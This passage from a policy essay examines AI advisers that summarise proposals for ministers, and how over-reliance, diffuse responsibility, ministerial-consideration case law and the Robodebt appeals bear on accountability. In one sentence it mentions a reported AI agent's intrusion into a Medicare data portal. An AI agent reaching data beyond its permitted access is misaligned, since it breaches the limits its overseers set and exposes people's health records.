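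A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, as well as with the user's apparent opinion. For example, a model may list methods when an aide asks how a department could recover more overpayments, but list objections when asked whether those methods are lawful. An easy test is to ask the question several ways and compare the answers. If they differ, there is good reason to look further, but matching answers may still be wrong, because a model given the same misleading proposal each time may repeat the same mistake.

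People do catch some of these errors. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, millions of users have easily spotted falsehoods in ChatGPT's answers. Those users presumably knew something about the subject in most cases, but ministers tend to ask for advice on subjects they know little about.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

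Many governments respond to the risk of bad algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that, on the available evidence, people cannot do the job these policies give them. As a result, a government can keep using a faulty or controversial system without fixing it, because a human is nominally in charge. The agency and the vendor can avoid answering for the harm, and the blame may fall on the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

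Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public should then review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency adopts it. By that standard, the UAE, which has promised "full human oversight" of its law-drafting system, would still have to show that the people reviewing the system's drafts notice the bad ones.

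The first flaw Green identifies is the easier one to dispute. The Parliament Magazine's article gives examples of oversight that worked, including people who took control of autonomous cars in danger and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, also defends the human role, and Green cites it as counterevidence. The West Point cadets were also able to resist wrong advice, following it in perhaps one case in 12.

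But the magazine's article also describes a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them. The article proposes that the law require tests of human oversight. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

In-Mind's article is more pessimistic. It says that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI would alone, and that where the AI exceeds human expertise, human involvement tends to make its decisions less accurate. This objection applies to only part of a cabinet's work. An AI system may well be better than a minister at estimating what a benefit cut would save, but the minister's judgement about whether the saving is worth the hardship can't be scored for accuracy, and voters can remove a minister whose judgement they dislike.

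The second flaw Green identifies is more serious for cabinet advice, because it can do damage even if people are fairly good at spotting errors. This can happen whenever a government treats a signature as proof that someone checked, as Australian ministers did with the Robodebt proposal. A note on an AI-written brief saying that an official has reviewed it could give the same false assurance, with less work behind it.

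### What helps the person reading the advice

Skitka tested two obvious remedies in a follow-up experiment with 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor telling students they must verify the aid's directions significantly reduced errors of either kind. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen prompt did not help either.

Teaching people about the errors worked better. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions. The trained students still followed more than two in five wrong prompts, and the training had no effect on omission errors. A course on AI mistakes may therefore make officials more likely to doubt what a brief contains, but no more likely to notice what it leaves out.

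Another approach is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts the quick acceptance of advice. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 paper whose title says that such functions can reduce over-reliance on AI. In the aircraft experiments, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, but members of the public still switched to the wrong answer in nearly a fifth of the cases where the AI was wrong. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the effect of answering first is unknown. Committing early may also make people cling to a bad first answer. For a policy brief, an official could write down the expected cost and the main legal risk before opening the AI's analysis, then explain any large difference.

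Telling readers how reliable the advice is can help if they take notice. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when they said testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response seemed sensible, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. A confidence rating on an AI brief is useful only if someone has checked that highly rated advice is right more often.

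Workload also affects whether people accept wrong advice. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. These findings support limiting how many AI-assisted briefs one official may clear in a day, but the research does not establish what the limit should be, and it would be the first safeguard dropped in a busy budget season.

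Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accordingly recommends override guidelines, continuous monitoring and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases. Such feedback is hard to provide in a cabinet office because a policy may take years to succeed or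 fail, and by then the officials have moved on.

A department could get faster feedback by planting errors in practice briefs and counting how many its staff catch. Some briefs should contain a false figure or an invented source. Others should be accurate in every sentence but leave out a legal warning in the source documents, because a test using only false statements would miss the kind of error that Skitka's training did not reduce.

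## Who is responsible when a minister follows bad AI advice?

Suppose a department prepares a 90-page proposal for recovering overpaid benefits. In an annex on page 74, a government lawyer warns that the scheme probably needs a change in the law. An official in the minister's private office, the small team that manages a minister's papers, gives the proposal to the department's AI adviser and asks for two pages on savings and delivery. The summary doesn't mention the warning. The official checks the summary's figures, finds them correct and puts it on top of the minister's papers. The minister reads the summary and agrees to the scheme. Two years later, after the department has imposed many wrongful debts, a court rules that the scheme is unlawful.

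Nobody in this case tried to mislead anyone, unlike Withnell in 2015. The table lists what each party knew and what it could have changed. The system owner is the official who runs the AI adviser, writes its system prompt and decides which documents it can use.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | The summary came from the AI adviser, and the full proposal was available | Could have asked whether a lawyer had approved the scheme |
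| Private office | The proposal had a legal annex, and the question covered only savings and delivery | Could have asked about legal risk, or put the annex in the minister's papers |
| Department head | Busy staff were using the adviser to shorten papers for ministers | Could have made a lawyer check every summary of a proposal like this |
| System owner | How often the adviser left out important points, if anyone had tested it | Could have instructed the adviser to report all legal advice, whatever the question |
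| Supplier | The model's general weaknesses, but nothing about this proposal | Could have warned the department about omissions |

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson examined the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread among many people. Governments usually respond by holding either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask, for each person, whether something they did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and with enough knowledge.

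All five parties in the example contributed to the outcome, the supplier most remotely, but they differ much more in what they knew. The private office official knew about the annex and asked a question that left it out. That is the most direct mistake, but it is forgivable if the department had told staff that the adviser would point out legal problems. The department head had never seen the proposal, but knew that rushed staff were using software to shorten legal documents and had the authority to stop them. Finding out was part of the department head's job, so not knowing is a poor excuse. The department head and the system owner should therefore answer for more of this failure than the official who sent the summary, even though an investigator would find the official's name first.

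Thompson's approach works less well when everyone is only slightly careless. Suppose four people see a summary, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the legal advice is missing. If they work independently, all four will miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If each relaxes a little because the other three are also checking, and the chance of noticing falls to 30 per cent, all four will miss it about 24 per cent of the time. The risk almost quadruples, but no single person's lapse looks serious enough to explain the harm.

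### Blaming the computer, or the nearest human

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The other three are "bugs", where developers dismiss errors as unavoidable; the computer as scapegoat, where people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor; and ownership without liability, where companies own software but avoid answering for the harm it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Moss and Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits all four for machine learning.

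If a department uses a language model on legal advice and the model's answer to an official omits a warning, the supplier could reply that every language model occasionally leaves things out. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the department used one on legal advice without a check. There may not even be a bug in the usual sense, because the official asked about savings and delivery and got an accurate answer to that question. The minister could tell parliament that the AI had failed to mention the warning. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, made a similar excuse in 2020 when he blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the uproar over school exam grades, although people had designed the algorithm and decided to use it. The department's contract may also limit what it can claim from the supplier.

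People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this would be unfair if the machine keeps learning, because nobody can in principle predict how it will behave. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap where nobody is responsible.

The argument has some force here because the supplier could not have predicted that the model would drop this warning from this summary. But everyone involved could have predicted that it would sometimes drop something important. Newspapers can't predict which of their articles will be libellous either, but they still employ lawyers to read them. Somebody made an ordinary human decision to put unpredictable software between a lawyer and a minister without a check. The gap would be wider if an AI recommendation took effect automatically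 unless someone objected, because there might be no human decision to examine in the individual case.

Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that one person may get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human nearest to the accident absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

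In the example, the person in the crumple zone would probably be the junior private office official whose name is on the email. The department could discipline the official, announce a training course and keep using the adviser as before. The minister's position is different, even though ministerial responsibility covers things the minister did not know about. Ministers accept that responsibility when they take the job, and they can change the system in ways a junior official generally can't, for example by refusing AI summaries of legal advice.

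When several organisations are involved, outsiders may be unable to tell who is to blame. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab, killing 157 people by a UN mission's count. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), whose headline greatly overstates what they said. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was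 at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part Claude had played, if any, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision. Even if that is right, it does not establish who that person was, what Maven displayed or how long the person had to check it. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), objected that no rule requires an independent audit or a public account after a strike like this.

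### What must a minister consider in person?

Courts decide whether a minister used a legal power properly, and can set the decision aside if not. They don't usually decide how much blame the minister deserves. Ministers may leave most decisions to officials. But when a minister does decide, the law may require them to consider certain things, and a brief that leaves one out can make the decision invalid.

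The leading Australian case is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986). A minister had to decide whether to grant land to a trust for its traditional Aboriginal owners. A mining company, Peko-Wallsend, had found a rich uranium deposit there and told the government how the grant would harm its interests, but the department's brief to the minister left this out. The High Court ruled against the minister. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs accepted that a minister can't read every relevant paper and may reasonably rely on a summary of the facts. But the summary must include every significant fact the minister is legally required to consider.

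This reasoning would also apply to an AI summary, because it depends on what the minister received, not on who or what wrote it. If the summary left out the lawyer's warning, a minister with a duty to consider that warning would not have done so, and a court could set the decision aside.

A minister's duty to consider a particular matter has to come from the law that gives the minister the power to act. If that law lists no considerations, the court will find a duty only where the law's subject, scope and purpose imply one. Much of what ministers do in cabinet involves no such power. For example, no statute says what a minister must think about before taking a spending proposal to colleagues. People given wrongful debts under a cabinet policy could still go to court, but the judges would ask whether the debts were lawful, and whether the minister had seen a warning would hardly matter. The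 case law on personal consideration therefore protects someone whose visa a minister cancels much better than someone harmed by a cabinet policy.

In England, businesses challenged regulations on the herbal product kava-kava in *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health* (2005). The minister had not known about certain research, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not invalidate the regulations. English law does not assume that ministers know whatever their officials know. This can work against the government, because a department can't defend an incomplete briefing by pointing out that one of its experts knew the rest. But a minister's ignorance makes a decision unlawful only if the law required the minister to consider the missing point, or if the point was so obviously important that ignoring it was irrational.

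Under this approach, showing that the AI adviser had processed the whole proposal, including the annex, would not help a department, because the minister would still not have known about the warning.

The judges in the kava-kava case also complained that they had seen only a description of the minister's briefing. They would have required the briefing itself, because an honest witness's account of a document often differs from what a court finds in it. For the same reason, a court examining AI advice should want the summary and the documents behind it rather than an official's recollection of them.

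A later English case is closer to the example. The Climate Change Act makes a single minister responsible for preparing policies that will meet the country's carbon budgets, which are five-year legal limits on emissions. In October 2021 a minister approved a strategy after learning that measurable policies would deliver 95 per cent of the cut required for 2033 to 2037. According to the judge's own summary, *FoE v BEIS summary* (Holgate, 2022), officials had worked out how much each policy would contribute but had not told the minister this, or which policies would make up the remaining 5 per cent. The court held that the minister could not judge the risk of missing the target without this information and had therefore broken the law. It ordered a new report to parliament.

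That brief was deficient even though the total was the department's real estimate. An AI summary could easily have the same problem. If it gave a minister the total savings from ten measures without mentioning that most came from one doubtful measure, checking the total against the source would not reveal the omission.

### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia examined how long a minister had spent deciding to cancel two men's visas. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court had overturned his earlier cancellations and ordered the men's immediate release from detention. The minister's office wanted to avoid releasing them. The law allowed him to cancel the visas again without hearing from the men, but only if he made the decision personally. From 7.37 pm, officials emailed his office about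 700 pages on the two cases. He cancelled one visa at 8.18 pm and the other at 8.25 pm.

Allowing for printing, the judges worked out that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases. The department's submissions and draft reasons alone came to 41 pages, so he would have had about a minute a page even if he had skipped every attachment. The court held that he had to engage in an "active intellectual process" and that 43 minutes was too short for one. It set both decisions aside.

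The minister had signed the department's draft reasons unchanged, including a statement that he had given full consideration to all the information before him. The judges accepted that he might have believed this, but they gave more weight to how little time he had spent on the decision. This matters for AI because a language model can produce, with almost no effort, pages of reasons in which a minister has "noted" and "considered" everything. Signing someone else's draft does not necessarily invalidate a decision, however. In a later case where a minister had also signed draft reasons unchanged, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal.

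If the minister had instead received a three-page AI summary, 43 minutes would have been plenty of time to read it, and the dispute would have been about the summary. The Federal Court of Australia saw no legal objection to summaries that are accurate and sufficiently comprehensive, but it warned that a court may infer from a seriously deficient one that the minister did not decide properly. It also warned against summarising arguments, as opposed to facts, because they can lose their force. A legal warning is an argument, so if an AI adviser shortens two pages on why a scheme is probably unlawful to "some legal risk", the minister won't see the reasons for concern.

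The court also considered what happens when a document never gets into the minister's papers. One man's lawyers had emailed arguments against a new cancellation to two government addresses at 6.12 pm, but nobody noticed them until the next morning. The court refused to treat the minister as knowing about them, partly because nobody had requested them and they arrived outside office hours. A court might also refuse to treat a minister as knowing about a warning from outside government that was saved in a folder the AI adviser can't search. A department should find it harder to make this excuse about its own lawyer's advice.

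Donnelly (2018) criticised *Carrascalao* as paradoxical because the judges decided the minister had not properly engaged with the cases as a whole, yet went to some lengths to show that he had engaged with particular parts of them. For example, they rejected the claim that he had given only token consideration to the letters from one man's solicitor. A court might similarly find that a minister who relied on an AI summary had clearly considered the savings on its first page but had never considered the law.

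The case is also unusual because the men could prove the timings. Some of the evidence existed only because the chief justice had ordered the government to explain why it had not released the men. In a later case before the Federal Court of Australia, a detained man without a lawyer argued that the minister had spent too little time on his case. He also complained that nobody had told him he could ask for documents showing how and when the minister made the decision.

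### Should the minister be excused?

The best case for excusing the minister is that nobody can run a department without trusting other people's work. If the AI adviser had summarised 200 proposals over two years and reported the legal advice every time, the minister would have had better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a new official. A minister who read every annex would make far fewer decisions and, not being a lawyer, might still misunderstand the annex. Punishing ministers for reasonable trust may also make them worse at their jobs, because they would ask for more signatures to protect themselves, and the signatures wouldn't show whether the advice was right. This argument is close to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's defence of Morrison, which the Royal Commission would not have accepted.

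One argument for holding the minister responsible is that a minister who relies on AI summaries has chosen to do so, or at least has not stopped it, and gets the political credit when the savings arrive. Two hundred good summaries are also weaker evidence than they seem. If nobody compared them with the originals, the minister knows only that no omission has come to light so far. The minister could also have asked, "Has a lawyer said in writing that this is legal, and can I see it?" Asking takes a minute, which is little effort for a scheme that would demand money from a great many people.

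Relying on bad advice is harder to excuse in a scheme like this one, because how much a minister checks should depend on what happens to people if the advice is wrong. A minister can reasonably approve a routine grant or a committee appointment from an AI summary, but should see the legal advice itself or talk to the lawyer who wrote it before imposing debts, cutting off payments or locking people up. The excuse is weaker still if the minister has seen an earlier warning, as Morrison had.

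Even a minister who deserves no blame should still have to explain the decision to parliament, as ministerial responsibility requires.

### An official who vouches for the advice

The most direct way to keep responsibility from getting lost among the five parties is to have one named official vouch for each piece of AI advice that reaches a minister. The heads of Australian departments signed off on budget proposals in much the same way.

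Those signatures did not prevent Robodebt, so the official should have to do more than vouch for having reviewed the summary. They should have to state what question the AI adviser answered, which documents it used, and where the legal advice is. In the example, the official would have had to write either "legal advice: annex, page 74" or "there is no legal advice". The page reference would have led the minister to the warning. Denying that the advice existed would have been a false statement by an identifiable person, which an inquiry can deal with much more easily than an omission from a summary.

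Elish's work suggests an objection to this: the named official could become the crumple zone, there only to take the blame. This will happen if the job is impossible. An official who vouches for 20 summaries a day, each based on a 60-page document, would need 40 hours to read one day's originals at two minutes a page. The official's signature means something only if they have enough time, access to all the source documents and the right to keep a summary out of the minister's papers. A department head who fails to provide these should answer for the bad summary.

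The others need duties too, because the named official can't fix the software or the timetable. The system owner should test the AI adviser for omissions before use and whenever the model changes, and give the department head the results in writing, so that the department head can't later claim not to have known about them. The department head should decide which papers staff may summarise with AI and which must reach the minister with the lawyer's own words intact. For proposals like Robodebt, the papers kept intact should include the independent written legal opinion that Kilgour described.

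The supplier's duties have to be in the contract, because a foreign software company doesn't answer to parliament the way a department does. The government should require it to disclose known weaknesses, give notice before changing the model and cooperate with inquiries. The best time to demand this is before signing, since a company has much less reason to agree once a department depends on its product and a scandal is under way.

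## How can people outside government challenge the advice?

An official who vouches for an AI summary answers to a department head, and perhaps later to an inquiry. That is little help to someone who wants a wrongful debt cancelled. People in the welfare cases had a right to appeal, which was free in Australia, but for years their appeals did almost nothing to change the policy.

### How the appeals failed

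People who received a robodebt had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips far older than the department had told them to keep. They also had to guess how officials had calculated the debt. Someone who saw only a demand for $5,005 couldn't point out that a computer had spread 13 fortnights' wages over 26. According to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), any interested Australian knew by March 2018 that some crude automation was involved. But officials kept the details secret, and even the legal aid solicitors and senior barrister who challenged the scheme in court did not know exactly how it worked.

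The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department, could reconsider a debt from scratch. A person first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the department had added without legal basis. They also needed a formal decision from the department before they could appeal to the tribunal, and officials refused to make one or delayed it.

Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, or about 400 of 794,000. This figure understates how many people objected, because nobody could count those who won, lost or gave up at internal review.

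Tribunal members ruled against the scheme around 210 times, but it could raise 20,000 new debts a week. At this first tier, members sat in private and did not publish their reasons. If the department had appealed, the second tier would have heard the case in public, and a loss there would have applied to everyone's debts. The department never appealed. It accepted each loss and kept using averaging for everyone else, which the Royal Commission found was deliberate.

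Dutch parents, by contrast, could get a public ruling from the highest court for benefit disputes, but the court ruled against them, upholding the all-or-nothing recovery rule until October 2019. Officials used its 2012 ruling as a reason not to soften the rule themselves.

### What finally worked

In Australia, challenging the advice took a court case. Lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid brought two challenges in the Federal Court. On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, Justice Davies made an order finding the debt unlawful. The department's decision was irrational in the legal sense because it had no evidence capable of proving a debt. Ministers already knew this, since the Solicitor-General had told the government much the same in private. But the order was public, and the department could not dismiss it as an isolated case.

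A class action then won people compensation and led to a second settlement in 2025, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Carney contrasts this with a 1977 High Court case about unemployment payments for school leavers, which took only months. At the time, Australia had not yet built most of the appeals system that was supposed to make such challenges easier.

In the Netherlands, much of the challenge to the advice came from journalists and members of parliament. Palmen's memo became public only because an MP asked questions. Parents could hardly have obtained it through their own appeals, since the tax service had kept it even from its own minister.

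### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made five recommendations about the tribunal:

- Services Australia, which now pays benefits, should identify first-tier cases that raise important legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials (20.1).
- Its lawyers should receive training on when to appeal and on the government's duty to litigate fairly (20.2).
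- The Department of Social Services should bring significant rulings to the attention of its head (20.3).
- The tribunal's replacement should publish important first-tier decisions (20.4).
- The government should revive the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that had advised on the appeals system (20.5).

Recommendation 17.1 was for the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under the recommendation, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

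The government accepted all six. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024, and its president can now refer a recurring problem to ministers, departments or the revived council. A department then has three months to report what it has done. The new tribunal can also publish anonymised first-tier decisions. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions from both tiers, having finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June.

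Carney reports that the tribunal's president made the first referral in December 2024, over a mistake in how Services Australia assigned wages to fortnights. The mistake had produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. The council declined to hold an inquiry, but the department suspended recovery of the debts fairly promptly, which is much better than what happened under Robodebt.

No appeal to the tribunal revealed another fault. From April 2022, officials were supposed to have a choice about cancelling unemployment payments, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically. The government suspended the penalties, and some of the most severe were due to resume in late October 2026. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

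### The promised law on automated decisions

Australia still has no general law of the kind recommendation 17.1 described. In its 2023 response, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government committed to developing a legal framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, which is roughly what it had promised in 2023.

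On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would require government bodies to disclose where they automate decisions, let a human override high-risk ones and offer a fast review. Her main example is aged care, where an algorithm decided people's funding for most of a year and no official could correct it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement recommendation 17.1 and the related proposal for an audit body.

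The government is unlikely to support the bill, because it is working on its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX's parliamentary record, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no votes after the bill's introduction. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator, but iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links the proposal to an AI agent's intrusion into a Medicare data portal, which is a different problem.

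A narrower privacy rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to state in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make, or directly help make, decisions that significantly affect people. They won't have to explain how the program works.

### Carney's argument about structural causes

Carney thinks the new tribunal treats individuals more fairly but does little about the reasons schemes like Robodebt come about. Carney draws on work by Jacob Priergaard, who traced Robodebt to Australia's budget process. The cabinet's spending committee expects each department to find savings. Human Services paid benefits, but another department controlled the rules for them, so Human Services could only make its service cheaper or pursue more overpayments. Automation offered a way to do both quickly and on a huge scale. Once the savings were in the budget,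 a minister would lose face by admitting the estimate was too high.

An appeal can cancel one debt without changing the scheme that produced it. Carney considers a future scheme that is legal but otherwise has all of Robodebt's faults. Because *Amato* succeeded on a point of law, there might be no way to stop such a scheme short of a change of government. Carney therefore wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and can act without waiting for complaints.

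Carney's argument about speed and numbers is convincing but may underrate individual cases, since *Amato* was one. The old tribunal's members ruled correctly about 210 times. If they had published the first few rulings in 2017, charities and journalists could have asked why the department was ignoring them, and the scheme might have ended years earlier. The tribunal can now publish such rulings, but it would have to choose the right cases.

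Carney's account of the budget applies to AI advisers at least as well as to debt-collecting software. If a minister needs savings by Friday, an official will ask the adviser to find them, and the people who will lose money won't be there to object.

### Why advice to a cabinet is harder to challenge

Someone wrongly issued with a debt can appeal against the letter, but a recommendation to cabinet doesn't decide any individual's case. Under a 1990 Australian High Court ruling, a decision generally has to be final and settle the matter to be reviewable, and advice doesn't meet either condition. Even the algorithm that sorts unemployed Australians into different employment services doesn't make a reviewable decision, although it affects what they must do to keep their payments. A paper that ministers read months before anyone designs the scheme is much further from being one.

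Affected people probably won't know about the advice either. Cabinet papers are confidential, and the government refused to repeal their exemption from freedom of information law. Suppose an AI adviser misreads a study and recommends a tighter disability test, ministers agree, and an official later refuses a woman's claim under the new test. She can argue that she meets the test, but she has no obvious way to find out that an AI advised ministers or that it misread the study.

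Rules on automated decisions mostly don't cover systems that only advise ministers. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legal authority. An advisory system makes no such decision. The new privacy rule wouldn't normally apply either, because a policy paper can be written without anyone's personal information. Carney cites José-Miguel Bello y Villarino's view that courts can adapt existing doctrine to software that does what officials used to do in individual cases, but less easily to a generative system that designs or evaluates policy.

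### Does European law reach it?

The EU's AI Act would not usually cover advice to ministers either. Its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration, helping judges and deciding who gets public benefits, but not advising a cabinet on policy. The Dutch tax service's risk model would probably have been on the list, since it helped officials decide whose benefits to check.

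The Act's right to an explanation has the same limit. A person has this right only if someone used the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The woman refused disability support could use it if the official had relied on such a system to assess her claim, but she couldn't use it to ask why ministers had tightened the test.

Public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before they use a high-risk system, but this requirement has also been delayed. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the start date as 2 December 2027, while the original text set it as August 2026. Rijo also describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers, who rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and do not average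 the results. A cabinet office could use this method for AI-assisted proposals without waiting for a law. A large saving for taxpayers could then not cancel out serious harm to a few thousand disabled people in the final score.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Having a human in the process may not satisfy that standard. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). A minister who approves a two-page AI summary without reading it might well fail that test, but the GDPR's restriction would not apply because the approval isn't a decision about a particular person.

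### What outsiders could use instead

Nobody can appeal against the advice directly, so outsiders have to challenge the resulting policy or the government's stated reasons for it. The table lists five ways to do so, starting with the earliest.

| Method | Who could use it | When | What secrecy would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before the decision | Welfare groups, frontline staff | While officials draft the proposal | Nearly everything, if it is a budget saving |
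| Published evidence and assumptions | Researchers, charities, journalists | Once the government announces the policy | The advice itself and the rejected options |
| AI use declared in papers laid before parliament | Members of parliament, then the public | When a bill or regulation arrives | What officials asked the adviser and what it answered |
| Questions in committee | Members of the committee | At hearings, mostly after the decision | Any advice the minister refuses to release |
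| Judicial review with disclosure | People the decision affects, if they have a lawyer | After a decision with legal effect | Cabinet papers, unless a court obtains them |

Consultation would do the most good before cabinet agrees to a scheme, because ministers could still drop the idea. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting the main advocacy groups before implementing changes to the social security system (12.3), but by then cabinet may already have agreed to them. Carney thinks no government will ever publicise a large savings measure in advance. The fallback is to launch such schemes as trials that the government can still change once users have seen them. The finance department would then have to accept that the savings may shrink. Robodebt also had pilots, but officials went ahead without evaluating them properly.

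Publishing the assumptions is the most promising of the five for budget measures. For Robodebt, the government would have had to publish something like "we assume that people earned the same amount every fortnight". Its own data already contradicted this, and a charity could have disproved it with one casual worker's payslips. A welfare lawyer could also have spotted the legal problem without seeing the secret legal advice. Outsiders can challenge a published assumption without knowing that an AI adviser was involved.

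The Royal Commission's recommendations 15.5 and 15.6 already require officials to document the assumptions behind measures like this and give them to the Department of Finance. The government could publish that document when it announces the policy. The usual argument for secrecy, that ministers need to debate freely, is weak here because an assumption about wages is not a minister's opinion. The more practical danger is that a department uses an AI system to produce 300 pages of supporting analysis that no charity has time to read. The published version should therefore be short and include a worked example of how the policy would affect one person.

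A declaration that AI helped to prepare a bill would give members of parliament a reason to ask questions. It would need to identify which estimates or recommendations came from the system, since "officials used AI tools" will soon be true of nearly every bill. Australian agencies already have to publish statements about their use of AI, but Carney cites a February 2026 study that found patchy compliance. A declaration on bills also would not have covered Robodebt, which went ahead without a bill because officials had told ministers that no new law was necessary.

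Committees can still ask about policies introduced without a bill. According to Carney, the Australian committees that looked at Robodebt lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the legal flaw. They would have needed less expertise to ask whether any government lawyer had ever advised that the scheme required legislation. If an AI system gave the advice, a committee member could also ask whether anyone had compared its summary with the original papers. An official may refuse to reveal the advice, but it would be harder to defend refusing to say whether anyone had checked it.

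Judicial review is the only one of the five that can force a government to stop. It can also reveal what officials left out of a minister's brief, as in the English climate case. But a claimant has to identify an unlawful act, and usually has to know roughly which document to ask for. Most people who depend on benefits also need someone else to pay for a lawyer. A legal aid commission ran *Amato*, and Carney warns that no law prevents a future government from again ordering such commissions not to bring public interest cases.

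## What records would show how the advice shaped a decision?

Two of the questions before the Robodebt commissions were about what people had said to one another. The two commissions disagreed about who had stopped PwC from delivering its final report, and the second left open whether officials had told Morrison that averaging was an established practice.

Investigators had less trouble with the altered 2015 proposal because the earlier minute and the later drafts survived for them to compare. AI advice could be easier to investigate than human advice, since someone usually has to type the question and the software can store every word of the answer. But a government has to decide to keep these records, and people can still use an AI tool that keeps none.

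### Draft advice, file notes and cabinet secrecy

A department that dislikes a lawyer's draft can avoid asking for the final version and later say it never had settled advice. To prevent this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, within three months of receiving draft advice, Social Services (recommendation 19.5) and Services Australia (19.6) either have it finalised or record why they decided not to.

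The government accepted both recommendations. In its 2023 response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet agreed that it is "never acceptable" to leave advice unfinished because it is unwelcome. When finalising a draft isn't feasible, lawyers at Services Australia must note the reason on the file.

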